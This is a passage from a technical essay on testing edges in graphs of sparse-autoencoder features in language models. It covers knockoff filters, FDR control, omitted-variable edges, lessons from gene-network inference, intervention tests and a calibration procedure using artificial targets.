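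This is compatible with the results on random seeds if common features persist while the extra features in a large dictionary vary from seed to seed. Lim and colleagues found that matched features from different seeds also fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so edges between them have a reasonable chance of recurring. But a larger or retrained dictionary also changes the features that the test conditions on, and none of these studies measured how often edges recur.

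### One concept spread over many features

Bhalla and colleagues describe another way a dictionary creates edges. In Llama 3.1 8B, many SAE features represent only part of a continuous concept. In most SAEs, some features for calendar years marked the last digit, becoming active every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Different features also responded to different days of the week. Features for different days exclude one another, so they have negative couplings in the Ising graph.

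Suppose one dictionary has a feature for each day of the week and another has only two features, for weekdays and weekends. The first dictionary's graph can have 21 negative edges between these features, and the second's can have at most one. Each edge may be correct for its own dictionary, but both sets of edges describe the same variable, the day of the week. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such alternative divisions help explain why features differ between training runs.

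Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the directions of GPT-2 features. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared with a new seed, but the space they spanned together did. Different runs seem to describe the same space with different features.

This division may have a limit. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* trained SAEs on artificial curved shapes. When the strength of the activation varied, as it does in real models, the benefit of extra features levelled off at about two features per dimension. But on Llama's activations, Bhalla and colleagues needed many more features than dimensions to reconstruct a concept well.

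### Testing groups of features

If the data can't separate individual features, an analyst can test groups. Dai and Barber (2016), in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*, developed group knockoffs for this purpose. The swap now exchanges whole groups with their knockoffs, so the knockoffs have to preserve only the covariances between different groups. In the knockoff formula, a matrix S with one block per group replaces the diagonal matrix D. Dai and Barber set each block to

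Sᵢ = γΣᵢ,

where Σᵢ is the covariance matrix within group i and γ is the largest number up to 1 for which 2Σ − S has no negative eigenvalues.

When the two features with a correlation of 0.99 form one group that is unrelated to the other groups, γ is 1 if the other groups permit it. The pair's knockoffs are then uncorrelated with the originals, instead of nearly identical to them.

As before, the analyst applies the knockoff+ rule, but now with one W per group, so the rule bounds the expected share of false groups. *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* (Chu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) allows all the entries within each block to vary instead of using a single γ, which can increase power. In simulations, *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (2020) also obtained more power by making the originals harder to reconstruct from the other variables and the knockoffs.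 All these constructions use Gaussian approximations, so the exact zeros of SAE features remain a problem.

### What a group edge means

A group edge means that two groups of features still carry information about each other once all the features outside them are known. For Gaussian data with an invertible covariance matrix, the edge is missing exactly when every entry of the precision matrix linking the two groups is zero. If A₁ and A₂ form one group, that group has an edge to section numbers, although neither feature has one alone. We can't tell from a group edge which feature in the group is responsible, and the edge may depend on only one of them.

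Even after grouping, nearly every edge between groups in a TopK SAE is still true. Once we know the activations of all features outside two groups, we also know how many features are active in the two groups combined, so more active features in one group mean fewer in the other.

Building a graph also requires using each group as the target in turn. Dai and Barber's version for several targets with correlated noise could be a starting point. Group knockoffs give a list of neighbouring groups for each target, and the e-value method for whole graphs can combine these lists. The smallest graph this method can return grows with the number of nodes. At q = 0.1, it has 40,960 edges for 8,192 separate features but 5,000 for 1,000 groups.

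*High-Dimensional Inference for Cluster-Based Graphical Models* (Eisenach, Bunea and colleagues, 2018) presents a method designed for graphs. It clusters the variables, then estimates a graph of either the cluster averages or the hidden variables behind the clusters. Both versions control the FDR for Gaussian data in the limit of large samples. Averaging works well for near-duplicate features but can erase a concept that is spread over several features. For example, if seven features each mark one day of the week with equal strength, their average shows that the text mentions a day but not which one.

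### Choosing between fine and coarse groups

The best group size may differ across the graph, so an analyst might test single features, small groups and large groups, then report only the most precise findings. *Catch me if you can* (Gablenz and Sabatti, 2023) shows why this can break FDR control. In its illustration, two of the ten findings across three levels are false, so the FDP is 0.2. Keeping only the most precise findings leaves five, two of them false, and raises the FDP to 0.4. True findings are often repeated at several levels, so this selection removes more of them than false ones.

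Gablenz and Sabatti's method, KeLP, converts the knockoff results at each level into e-values. It then chooses non-overlapping groups, favouring smaller ones, under the condition that guarantees FDR control in e-BH. They tested it on 1,000 simulated variables in blocks of five, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. With weak signals KeLP mostly reported groups, and with strong signals it was about as precise as a test of single variables. It kept the FDR below its target and lost little power compared with the uncorrected selection.

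Yu and colleagues use generalized e-values to control the FDR separately at every level. They note that a low FDR for features does not ensure a low one for groups. For example, if 18 true features lie in three groups and two false ones lie in two other groups, the FDP is 0.1 for features but 0.4 for groups. Their method can test groups with group knockoffs and single features with data splitting, since high correlations weaken knockoffs for single features. However, they assume that a group is null exactly when all its members are null, which is false for exact duplicates such as A₁ and A₂.

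### Forming the groups

The analyst must fix the groups before testing the edges. With fixed-X knockoffs and one outside target, the analyst can safely build the groups from the predictors' values, because the method treats those values as fixed. In a graph, every feature is also a target, so groups built from the same rows depend on the target values used in the tests. A clustering algorithm might, for instance, separate features in a way that exaggerates chance correlations between groups.

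One solution is to group features by their directions in the dictionary, which are fixed before the analyst collects any test text. This may catch near-duplicates, but Bhalla and colleagues found that it did poorly for concepts spread over several features. For those, the analyst can use a separate set of documents to group features by their joint activity, or by the absolute size of their couplings in an Ising graph fitted to those documents. The analyst then keeps the groups fixed and tests the edges on documents that weren't used to form the groups.

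## Does a real statistical edge show how the model computes?

If a method meets all its assumptions and makes no mistakes, every edge it reports joins two features that carry information about each other, given the rest of the graph. This doesn't establish that the model computes one from the other, or that it uses either. *Knockoffs for the Mass* presents conditional dependence as a relaxation of the causal question, which is often impossible to answer from observational data.

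### Edges from omitted variables

In the Gaussian legal example, leaving legal text (A) out of the graph creates an edge between court names (B) and section numbers (C), because their correlation of 0.5 comes entirely from A.

Valid knockoffs do not prevent this. Without A in the graph, B does help predict C, so B is not null and selecting it is not an error. Even in a graph with an FDR of zero, every edge could be due to omitted variables.

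Recording A imperfectly removes only part of the edge. Suppose the graph contains a noisy version of A, equal to A plus independent noise of variance t. Once we know this version, A still has a variance of t/(1 + t). B and C share that remainder, so their partial correlation is

t / (1 + 2t).

With t = 0.1 this is about 0.08, or roughly eight standard errors from zero with 10,000 independent rows.

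One omitted variable can also create many edges. If A drives m features the way it drives B and C, and A is missing from the graph, every pair of those features has a partial correlation of 1/m. The edges weaken as m grows because the other features together predict most of A's variation. With 50 such features, there are 1,225 edges, each with a partial correlation of 0.02. In a graph of only these features, each estimated partial correlation would be about ten standard errors from zero with 250,000 independent rows. A dense block of weak positive edges is therefore a reason to look for a missing common cause.

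### Edges from common effects

Including a variable can create an edge too. Let D and E be independent early-layer features with variance 1, and let a later feature F equal D + E plus independent noise of variance 1. The partial correlation of D and E given F is −0.5, because once we know F, a high D makes a low E more likely.

A graph that mixes layers would therefore join D and E only because the model uses both to compute F. The two-layer graphs described earlier avoid this because their tests of early features never condition on later ones.

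### What a feature graph leaves out

Some omissions are the analyst's choice, because any feature discarded by screening can play the part of A.

The SAE also leaves out information. Its reconstruction ĥ differs from the activation h, and several features may depend on information in that difference. A weakly present concept may also fall below the encoder's threshold, so its feature is zero even though the activation still contains a trace of it. In both cases the graph has at best a noisy version of A.

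A graph of a single layer omits all earlier layers. The model may compute B and C from something it represented five layers earlier, which no feature in the current layer captures.

An edge can also come from how the text is written. Lawyers use both court names and section numbers in contracts and judgments, so an edge could connect the features for the two even if the model recognised them from different words, by separate computations, and never represented legal text at all.

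Adding more variables does not fully solve this problem, because a language model computes its activations from the text by a fixed rule. Once we know the whole text, every feature has only one possible value, so no features are dependent and the graph has no edges. Edges between features appear only because the graph leaves something out, and which ones appear depends on what it leaves out.

### A large test on gene regulation

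Biologists have a similar problem when they try to work out which genes regulate which others. They usually use transcriptomes, which record how much RNA each gene produces. Most of the regulators are transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes.

Kernfeld, Keener and colleagues (2024), in *Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference*, used model-X knockoffs to infer gene regulatory networks. Knockoffs let them account for indirect regulation, nonlinear responses and user-supplied covariates, which simpler approaches such as permutation handle badly. They compared the inferred links with gold standards, including chromatin immunoprecipitation (ChIP), which finds where a transcription factor binds to DNA. The observed FDR exceeded the reported FDR, and they concluded that unmeasured confounding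 (omitted common causes) is a major reason for the false links.

An incomplete gold standard could produce the same gap. If 90 of 100 reported links are real but the reference lists only two thirds of all real links, about 60 will match and the FDR will appear to be 40% when it is 10%. Kernfeld and colleagues adjusted their estimates for this. ChIP has a further weakness as a reference, because a transcription factor can bind near a gene without affecting it. Binding and perturbation experiments seldom identify the same set of direct targets.

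Badly built knockoffs are the other rival explanation, since Barber and colleagues showed that errors in the assumed distribution of the predictors can raise the FDR. In *Distilling direct effects via conditional differential gene expression analysis*, Gu, Skelton and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem with knockoffs built from a model in which a few hidden factors explain the correlations between genes. The data usually suggested five to seven factors. When they limited the model to four or fewer, the FDR exceeded its target, whether that target was 0.1 or 0.2.

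Simulated targets can help distinguish the two explanations. The analyst keeps the real predictor measurements and computes an artificial target from a few of them, so no variable that affects the target is missing. Too many false selections on such targets would suggest a problem with the knockoffs. If the FDR is correct on these targets and too high only when measured against the gold standard, confounding is the more likely cause, although flaws in the gold standard could still contribute.

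Other evidence from the bacterium *E. coli* makes confounding plausible. *E. coli gene regulatory networks are inconsistent with gene expression data* (2019) found only a modest correlation between the expression of transcription factors and that of their known targets, and it was positive even for factors that repress their targets. The known network fitted the expression data no better than random networks. We would expect these results if a factor's RNA level poorly reflected its protein activity, or if some unmeasured condition raised the expression of both the factor and its target.

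*Optimal adjustment sets for causal query estimation in partially observed biomolecular networks* tested a small *E. coli* network on 260 expression profiles from 154 conditions. Many pairs that should have been conditionally independent under the network were not. To account for this, the study added a two-headed arrow, the usual symbol for an unmeasured common cause, to the graph. A missing direct link could also have caused some of these failures.

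Adjusting for known confounders may leave too little signal to work with. Kernfeld's 2025 essay *Gene regulatory network inference is a venus fly trap for quants* describes an attempt to remove batch effects (differences between groups of samples processed together). The attempt reduced statistical power by 95%, which left it unclear whether the error rates had improved. Kernfeld suspects that batch effects, or regulation that acts after a gene has produced its RNA, confound the data in a way that can't be corrected.

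### Knockoffs on perturbation experiments

Gu and colleagues applied knockoffs to data from 1,284 experiments. Each experiment suppressed one gene in a group of cells and compared the RNA levels of 8,563 genes with those in 10,691 control cells. A BH analysis at a level of 0.05 found 123,043 links from a suppressed gene to a responding one, about 96 per experiment.

Many of these responses may be indirect, because a suppressed gene changes a second gene, which changes a third. Gu and colleagues tested whether each gene's response remained after accounting for all the other genes. They used the correlations between genes to make knockoffs of the genes' test scores rather than of the measurements in each cell. They made five knockoffs per gene, which lowers the smallest possible non-empty list at this level from 20 genes to 4. They found 42,676 links, about 33 per experiment.

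The perturbations were the input to this analysis, so they cannot confirm its results. The outside check was STRING, a database that scores the evidence for associations between proteins. On average, the knockoff links had higher scores than the BH links at the same nominal level. They still scored higher on curated databases and on joint mentions in the literature when compared with an equal number of the strongest BH links. This is good evidence that the knockoff links are more informative, but it does not give an FDR, because two proteins can interact without one gene regulating the other, and a real regulatory link may be missing from STRING.

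Gu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 500 genes, of which 50 directly affected a disease. At a nominal level of 0.1, about a third of the genes selected by BH and more than half of those selected by a lasso had no direct effect. With knockoffs, the share was 4% to 6%. But the analysis included every gene that affected the disease, so the simulation did not test how the methods perform when causes are omitted.

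Gu and colleagues interpret a selected gene as one that the perturbation affects directly, but a gene can also be selected because of a common effect. If the perturbation and an unaffected gene both influence a third gene, conditioning on the third gene links them, just as F linked D and E. In a separate comparison of mice with and without a mutation that causes epilepsy, 32 of the 167 genes that the knockoffs selected did not differ significantly between the two groups in an ordinary test. Common effects could explain some of the 32, and so could low power or direct and indirect effects that cancel out.

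Another result from Gu and colleagues shows why a baseline matters. In skin cells from psoriasis patients, 2,780 genes differed between diseased and healthy areas. After they adjusted for the 88 genes they had selected with knockoffs, only 416 still differed. Adjusting for any 88 genes would reduce the power of the remaining tests, so this drop does not by itself show that the selected genes transmit most of the effects. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their selection with random sets.

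Their method also excludes variables that are usually zero, as typical SAE features are. The normal approximation fails for genes with too many zeros, so they dropped genes detected in fewer than 1% of the psoriasis cells and kept only those detected in more than 5% of the epilepsy cells. The average feature in the Gemma study is active too rarely to meet either threshold.

### Where the comparison with cells ends

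A feature graph has the same statistical problem as these gene networks. Its nodes capture only part of what happens inside the model, and sources of text can act like batches. If a dataset mixes court records with chat forums, any two features whose activity differs between the sources can become dependent.

Language models are much easier to experiment on than cells, though. Biologists measure RNA and have to guess at most of the proteins, whereas researchers can record every number that an open-weight model computes. Measuring a cell's RNA usually destroys the cell, so the perturbation experiments had to compare different cells, with as few as five for some genes. Researchers can run a language model on the same passage twice, once normally and once with a single feature changed.

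### How an intervention tests an edge

To test whether an early feature A influences a later feature B, a researcher runs the model twice on the same passage and records B each time. On the second run, the researcher adds a multiple of A's dictionary direction to the activation at the early layer and lets the model compute the remaining layers. Everything else is identical, so the change in A, rather than an omitted property of the text, must have caused any difference in B.

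This measures A's total effect, including any effect through other features. Suppose raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5 and directly raises C by 0.1, and raising B by 1 raises C by 0.4. The total effect of A on C is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Holding B at its original value during the second run would leave only the direct effect of 0.1.

If the effects are linear, the direct ones follow from the total ones without further runs. Let G be the matrix of direct effects and T the matrix of total effects. Adding up the paths of every length gives

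T = G + G² + G³ + … = (I − G)⁻¹ − I, so G = I − (I + T)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, used a method called inverse sparse regression to learn a causal network of 788 genes from perturbation data. An omitted variable does much less harm here than in a graph from observations. If B is missing, its contribution counts as part of the direct effect of A on C, but the calculation does not create an influence where there was none.

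Two features in the same layer cannot influence each other on a given token, so an intervention has to test the explanation for the edge between them. If a researcher suspects that an earlier feature A explains the edge between B and C, they can fix A at the same value in every passage and estimate the edge again. In the Gaussian example, the edge would disappear, even though A is not a node in the graph.

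A missing effect is harder to interpret. Suppose C equals the larger of A and B, and both are 1. Removing either one alone leaves C unchanged, although the model uses both. Interventions can also create activations that ordinary text never produces, such as a "golden retriever" feature without the "dog" feature. We may learn little about the model's normal computation from how it responds to those.

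Attribution methods estimate the effects of many interventions at once from the gradient, the rate at which B changes for a very small change in A. The estimate can be far off when a feature has a threshold. If B = ReLU(A − 1) and A is 0.8, the gradient and the predicted effect are both zero, but raising A to 1.5 would raise B from 0 to 0.5. Links based on similarity also need to be checked by intervention, since not all of those in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* proved causal.

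### Correcting for thousands of interventions

There are about 17 billion possible links between two layers with 131,072 features each. Intervening on one feature in the earlier layer shows how every feature in the later layer responds, so testing every link on 1,000 passages would take about 131 million modified runs. It would also produce 17 billion effect estimates, many of them large by chance.

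A test of whether an effect is exactly zero would not be much use, because almost any change to an activation slightly changes most of the numbers after it. A better comparison is with random directions. The researcher changes the activation by the same amount in N random directions and counts how many of them affect B at least as much as A does. If the count is K, the p-value is

(1 + K) / (1 + N).

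A p-value computed from N random directions cannot be smaller than 1/(1 + N), so a full search takes a lot of computation. For BH to report 100 of 131,072 later features at q = 0.1, their p-values must be below about 8 in 100,000, which requires roughly 13,000 random directions.

A statistical graph can make this practical by providing a shortlist. Suppose a two-layer graph has 50,000 edges and the interventions use separate documents. If 10,000 of the edges are to pass BH at q = 0.1, the p-value cutoff is 0.02, which 49 random directions are enough to reach. The graph's own FDR then matters less because the interventions provide the evidence for each link, but they won't find any influence that the graph missed.

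The correction should cover all the interventions together, because controlling the FDR for each one separately does not control it overall, just as controlling it at each node does not control it for the whole graph. In a simulation in Kernfeld's 2023 post *What FDR control doesn't do*, combining two lists, each produced by BH at 10%, gave an FDR of about 16%. Similarly, the 5% level in Gu and colleagues' perturbation study applies to each experiment's list, not to all 42,676 links together.

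The tests are also likely to be strongly dependent, since an intervention that disrupts an activation can change thousands of later features at once. Kernfeld gives an extreme example of 1,000 tests with identical p-values and no real effects. BH at 10% reports nothing in about 90% of the runs and all 1,000 in the rest. The FDR matches the 10% target, but a researcher who runs the test once and gets a long list of affected features has little reason to trust that list. Repeating the intervention at different strengths and on new documents would help to show whether the list is false.

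### Edges in networks that have learned nothing

Another control is a network with the same architecture as the trained model but random weights. Its graph indicates which edges the text and the architecture can produce without training.

There are good reasons to expect many true edges even in an untrained language model. The model gives each token its own random vector, so a percentage sign still has a recognisable direction that an SAE can learn. Its attention layers, which pass information between tokens, mix in the vectors of earlier words even when their weights are random. The activation on the word "Court" can therefore carry a trace of a preceding "Supreme". Features for the current word and for that trace would tend to be active together because the two words often appear together, and the edge between them could be true, stable across samples and easy to label.

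A network with random weights processes real text and preserves the relations in it, unlike the shuffled control in the Gemma study. A fair comparison would involve training a new SAE on the random network with the same settings and applying the same edge test to the same documents. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix is a possible alternative to drawing new random ones, because it preserves the distribution of weights in each matrix.

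If both graphs have similar numbers of edges and similarly coherent groups, those properties are not evidence that training created the structure. The difference between the edge counts is not the number of learned edges, because the two dictionaries contain different features. An edge that appears in both graphs could still matter to the trained model, which may have learned to use a relation that was already present in its activations.

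Interventions need the same random-network baseline. Changing an early feature of a random network also changes later ones, because each layer still computes its activations from those of the previous layer. This influence is real but serves no purpose. Measuring the effect on the model's predictions is more informative, since a random network has no skill at predicting the next token to lose. Gerasimov and colleagues used this measure when they removed single features from GPT-2's activations. The corresponding test for an edge would block only one feature's influence on the other and measure how much worse the predictions become.

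## How can a feature graph be tested before its error rate is believed?

The FDP of a finished feature graph is unknown, but an analyst can test the knockoffs before using them and try the whole analysis on artificial targets with known neighbours. The procedure below does both. Its example is a two-layer graph, which avoids the circularity of model-X knockoffs within one layer. The predictors are 512 features of an early layer, and the targets are 200 features of a later layer.

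### Fix the claim and the nodes

The analyst first writes down what an edge means, which here is that an early feature and a later one are dependent given the other 511 early features, at a random token in a document from a named source. The list of nodes is part of that definition, since dropping a node can create edges between others. If the analyst changes the list after seeing the graph, they may keep the version with the most interesting edges, and the FDR bound doesn't cover that choice.

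At this stage, rare features may turn out to be active in too few of the documents for their edges to be detected, and near-duplicates need grouping. Knockoffs at q = 0.1 are also a poor choice if most targets have far fewer than ten neighbours.

### Divide the documents

One set of documents trains the dictionary, a second fits the knockoff generator, and a third tests the edges. Each document in the second and third sets contributes only one token, so that the rows are independent.

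The generator needs a separate set of documents because it can memorize the ones it is trained on. Shen, Yan and Zhao explain in *DeepDRK* how this happens in neural networks. In continuous data, each combination of the other features' values occurs only once, so the network sees it with only one value of the feature it has to imitate. The network can learn to return that value, which makes the knockoff almost identical to the original.

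The analyst should also hold back part of the second set for the checks below. *Deep Knockoffs* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2018) ran all its checks on data the generator had not seen. If knockoffs look much better on the fitting documents than on the held-back ones, the generator has memorized its data.

### Choose a knockoff generator

Gaussian knockoffs are the simplest choice, but they lack the exact zeros of SAE features. Romano and colleagues instead train a neural network that takes an observation and some random noise and returns a knockoff. Training penalizes changes in the joint distribution of originals and knockoffs when features are swapped with their knockoffs. A further penalty keeps knockoffs from resembling their originals too closely.

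One of the tests by Romano and colleagues uses data much like SAE data. In each observation, 30 of 100 variables, chosen at random, share one Gaussian value and the rest are zero. At q = 0.1, knockoffs that matched only the means and covariances failed to control the FDR, while the network's knockoffs controlled it. However, because exactly 30 variables are non-zero, any 99 values determine the remaining one. Strictly valid knockoffs would therefore have to be exact copies, and every variable would be null under the conditional independence definition. Romano and colleagues instead counted a selection as false if the variable's coefficient in the simulated target was zero. The result is encouraging for data with many zeros, but it doesn't show that the network produced valid knockoffs.

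Shen and colleagues compared this generator with their own, DeepDRK, and three other neural generators. They used 100 variables from mixtures of three Gaussian distributions and a nominal level of 0.1:

| Generator | FDR, 200 observations | Power | FDR, 2,000 observations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDRK | 0.116 | 0.791 | 0.081 | 0.973 |
| KnockoffGAN | 0.390 | 0.971 | 0.118 | 0.973 |
| sRMMD | 0.720 | 0.998 | 0.658 | 1.000 |
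| Deep Knockoffs | 0.735 | 0.999 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| DDLK | 0.772 | 0.971 | 0.725 | 1.000 |

The high power in the lower rows is of little use when most selections are false. A generator's results in its own paper are evidently a poor predictor of its performance on other data, and this caution applies to DeepDRK too. DeepDRK also has a weakness with sparse features. After training, it mixes each knockoff with a small multiple of a value from another row of the data. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, the mixture is non-zero on about 2%, which makes the knockoff distinguishable from the real feature.

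Two other methods build knockoffs by regression. They predict each variable from the others, then add a prediction error from a randomly chosen row. *PLSKO* (Yang, Menkhorst and colleagues, 2025) uses partial least squares, which summarizes the predictors in a few components. In simulations with 500 variables, half of them squares of the other half, PLSKO with 12 components was the only method that kept the FDR at its target of 0.05 for every sample size. On RNA measurements from 71 blood samples with simulated targets, its most thorough version kept the modified FDR near 0.05. Its competitors had error rates around 0.2 and slightly less power. PLSKO with looser settings did no better than the competitors. With more than three times as many variables as samples, it could lose both its power and its FDR control.

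*When knockoffs fail* (Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2024) uses the lasso for the same purpose. Its faster version builds all the knockoffs in parallel, each without accounting for the others, which is only an approximation. For two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the two knockoffs would have a correlation of 0.5³ = 0.125 instead of 0.5.

Neither regression method suits SAE features without changes, because these features are often exactly zero and a prediction plus a random error almost never is. For each feature, a better generator would first draw whether the knockoff is active, using a model that predicts this from the other features and the knockoffs already made. If the knockoff is active, the generator would then draw its strength from a second model. If both models were correct, the knockoffs would be valid.

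### Test the swap property

If the swap property holds, no classifier can distinguish original data from swapped data better than chance. Suppose the analyst has held back 4,000 documents, each of which gives a row of 512 original values and 512 knockoffs. The analyst picks a random half of the features and swaps them with their knockoffs in 2,000 of the rows. A classifier trains on half of all the rows and then predicts which of the other 2,000 contain the swap. Its accuracy should be about 50%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. An accuracy of 54% would be strong evidence that the swap property fails. The analyst then repeats the test with other random halves of the features.

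Swapping every feature at once can miss invalid knockoffs. Suppose each knockoff row is an independent new row from the same distribution. A classifier could not detect a swap of all originals with all knockoffs. But if we swap only court names (B) in the Gaussian legal example, their correlation with legal text (A) drops from 0.71 to zero. Romano and colleagues therefore test both full and partial swaps.

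Blain and colleagues use a weaker check, in which the classifier is given either an original row or a knockoff row, but never both together. On brain scans with 1,000 variables, it recognized Gaussian knockoffs with 95% accuracy, and the FDP was too high in tests with simulated targets. With their own knockoffs, accuracy was 51% and the error rate was under control. But when they paired half the rows of valid knockoffs with the wrong originals, FDR control failed, and this check could not detect the problem because the classifier is never given a row together with its knockoff.

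Blain and colleagues add a second check for this problem, in which an algorithm matches each knockoff row to a similar original row. They treat the knockoffs as invalid if the algorithm doesn't recover the true pairs, but this can reject valid knockoffs. If the predictors are independent of each other, for instance, valid knockoffs can be independent of the originals, and then no algorithm can recover the pairs. Many SAE features are only weakly correlated, so the partial swap is a safer test.

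The classifier must detect more than differences in averages, so a plain linear model is a poor choice. The analyst should first try it on Gaussian knockoffs, which lack the original features' zeros. If it can't detect that difference, it is too weak to be useful. The analyst must also check how similar the knockoffs are to their originals, since exact copies pass every swap test but can never lead to a selection.

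Passing these tests does not prove that the swap property holds. A classifier may miss errors in rare features, and small errors add up over many rows in the divergence bound of Barber and colleagues. But Romano and colleagues point out that rough knockoffs can fail these tests and still control the FDR. The next step is therefore to measure the error rate itself.

### Calibrate on artificial targets

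The analyst keeps the real early-layer features but replaces the later feature with an artificial target, computed from ten randomly chosen early features (its parents) plus noise. Every other early feature is null by construction, so the analyst can calculate the false discovery proportion (FDP) exactly. The analyst then repeats this 200 times, each time with new parents, new noise and a fresh sample of documents.

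Suppose the mean FDP is 0.14 at q = 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the mean is

0.15 / √200 ≈ 0.0106,

so the excess of 0.04 is nearly four standard errors. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the pipeline fails. A mean of 0.11 would be inconclusive, as it is less than one standard error above the target. Halving the standard error would take 800 repetitions.

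Empty lists can also make the mean FDP misleadingly low, because each one counts as zero. If half the lists are empty and the rest have an average FDP of 0.2, the mean is 0.1. This is a concern with ten parents, since knockoff+ at this level returns an empty list unless it can make at least ten selections. The analyst should therefore record the power and the share of empty lists, and repeat the test with, say, 30 parents.

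The artificial targets should resemble real ones. Blain and colleagues fitted a lasso to one set of brain scans and used its coefficients to simulate a target for another set, which gave a realistic pattern of parents. For SAE features, the analyst could pass the weighted sum of the parents through a threshold, so that the target is zero on most tokens. The form of the target can greatly affect power. Shen and colleagues found that Deep Knockoffs, tested on gene activity in 10,000 single cells, had a power of 0.73 with a linear target but 0.14 with a nonlinear one.

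Testing one target at a time doesn't check the step that combines the per-target lists into a graph. To check that step, the analyst has to simulate all 200 targets together, with some shared noise, and calculate the false discovery proportion of the whole graph.

If the pipeline fails, the analyst can change the generator's settings and try again. Yang and colleagues tuned PLSKO this way. After many attempts, however, one setting may pass by luck, so the final choice needs to be tested on a fresh set of artificial targets.

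Passing the calibration test shows that the average FDP was acceptable for the kinds of target the analyst simulated. Real targets may depend on the features in other ways. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a single list can also have a much higher FDP than the average. The artificial target has no causes outside the 512 features, so calibration doesn't measure how many edges come from omitted variables. Only interventions can show whether an edge reflects influence.

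### Run the analysis

Only now does the analyst use the third set of documents, with the generator, the importance measure and the levels already fixed.

The importance measure must treat originals and knockoffs alike, including during training. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) warns against training a model on the originals alone and then measuring how much worse it predicts when a knockoff replaces an original. The model may have fitted chance patterns in the original column that the knockoff doesn't share, so even a null feature can get a positive W.

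If most features are null, small positive and negative W values should be about equally common. A large excess of small positive values is a good reason to repeat the calibration, although weak real edges can also cause it. Shen and colleagues found that the competing generators shifted the null values upwards. This leaves fewer negative values to count, which lowers the threshold and lets in more false selections.

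### Test a few chosen edges separately

If only a few edges matter, the conditional randomization test is an alternative to knockoffs. It tests one feature and one target at a time:

1. Measure how strongly the feature and the target are related, for example by how often they are active together.
2. Draw new values for the feature from its distribution given the other predictors, ignoring the target.
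3. Measure the relation again with the new values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 M times and count the K results that are at least as large as the original one.

The p-value is (1 + K)/(1 + M).

Suppose we redraw the court-name feature (B) in the original legal example, using its separate rates in legal and other passages. B and the section-number feature (C) are then active together in 34 passages on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A real count of 34 is therefore no evidence of an edge, but a count of 50 would be.

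This test needs the distribution of only one feature given the others. Knockoffs are harder to build, as *Semi-knockoffs* notes, because the swap property involves all the features jointly. The test can even work for a single edge within one layer, because the analyst can model the feature at one end from the rest without using the feature at the other end.

Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. For 50 edges with a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, each p-value must be at most 0.001, which takes at least 999 redraws per edge. A faster version predicts the target from the other features once and then works with the prediction errors. Blain and colleagues cite a proof that one form of this version is doubly robust, meaning that a good model of the target can make up for errors in the model of the feature. In their own simulations, knockoffs did not reliably have this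 property.

As with screening, the analyst must choose the edges without looking at the test documents.

### Repeat the knockoffs and combine the runs

A second draw of knockoffs can give a different list, so the analyst should run the procedure several times on the same data. Yang and colleagues recommend at least 25 runs. The analyst can then combine the runs by averaging each feature's e-values and applying e-BH to the averages.

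Suppose a target has 100 candidate neighbours, and each of five runs selects 20 of them at a level of 0.1, with one W value at or below −T. Each selected feature then gets an e-value of 100/(1 + 1) = 50 in that run. If 15 features are selected in all five runs, five in four runs and five in only one, their average e-values are 50, 40 and 10. To report 20 features at q = 0.1, e-BH needs the 20th largest average to be at least 100/(0.1 × 20) = 50, but it is only 40. No other number of features meets the corresponding threshold, so e-BH reports nothing, even though every run selected 20 features.

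A stricter level within each run can help. If the runs had selected the same features at a level of 0.05, with no W values at or below −T, all the e-values would double and e-BH would report 20 features at q = 0.1. Sun and colleagues note that nobody knows the best level for the single runs. Fischer and Sechidis (2025) write in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* that the analyst may choose this level after seeing all the data without losing error control.

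How often an edge recurs is not an error rate. In the ReLU example, Gaussian knockoffs would select the same null feature in almost every run because their distribution is wrong, and neither redrawing them nor sampling new text would correct that. A low frequency can mean either a false selection or a real effect that the method has little power to detect, as Yang and colleagues point out.

### Choose q after seeing the results

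In the example with averages of 50, 40 and 10, e-BH reports nothing at q = 0.1 but reports 20 features at q = 0.125. With e-values, the analyst may look at both results and report the second. The guarantee then changes from a bound on the FDR to

average of (FDP / chosen q) ≤ 1.

This follows from the earlier proof for e-BH. With m candidates, each reported null with e-value e adds at most qe/m to the FDP, and therefore at most e/m to FDP/q, whatever q the analyst chose. The nulls' e-values sum to at most m on average.

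This helps most with small neighbourhoods. Fischer and Sechidis simulated targets with three true predictors. At a fixed level of 0.2, ordinary knockoffs found nothing in 1,490 of 2,000 runs. In those runs, their method reported an average of 3.27 variables at an average level of 0.313. In the other 510, it reported the same variables as ordinary knockoffs, but at a lower average level of 0.178.

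The new guarantee does not mean that graphs with a chosen q of 0.1 have an average FDP of at most 0.1. Suppose the analyst chooses 0.1 in a tenth of data sets, where every edge is false, and 0.5 in the rest, where every edge is true. The average ratio of FDP to q is 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1, so the guarantee holds even though the graphs with a q of 0.1 have an FDP of 1. The guarantee also does not cover an analyst who reruns an ordinary procedure at many levels and reports the best result. If no true edges exist and the analyst runs BH at every level until it finds something, the ratio has no finite average.

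### Look for missing edges

A graph with a low FDR can still miss true edges. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Gaussian Graphical Models via Exchangeable Sampling* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether a given graph contains all the true edges of a Gaussian graphical model. The test generates copies of the data that keep each variable's mean and variance and the covariances along the graph's edges, then checks whether the real data differ from the copies. About 100 copies are enough for a test at the 5% level.

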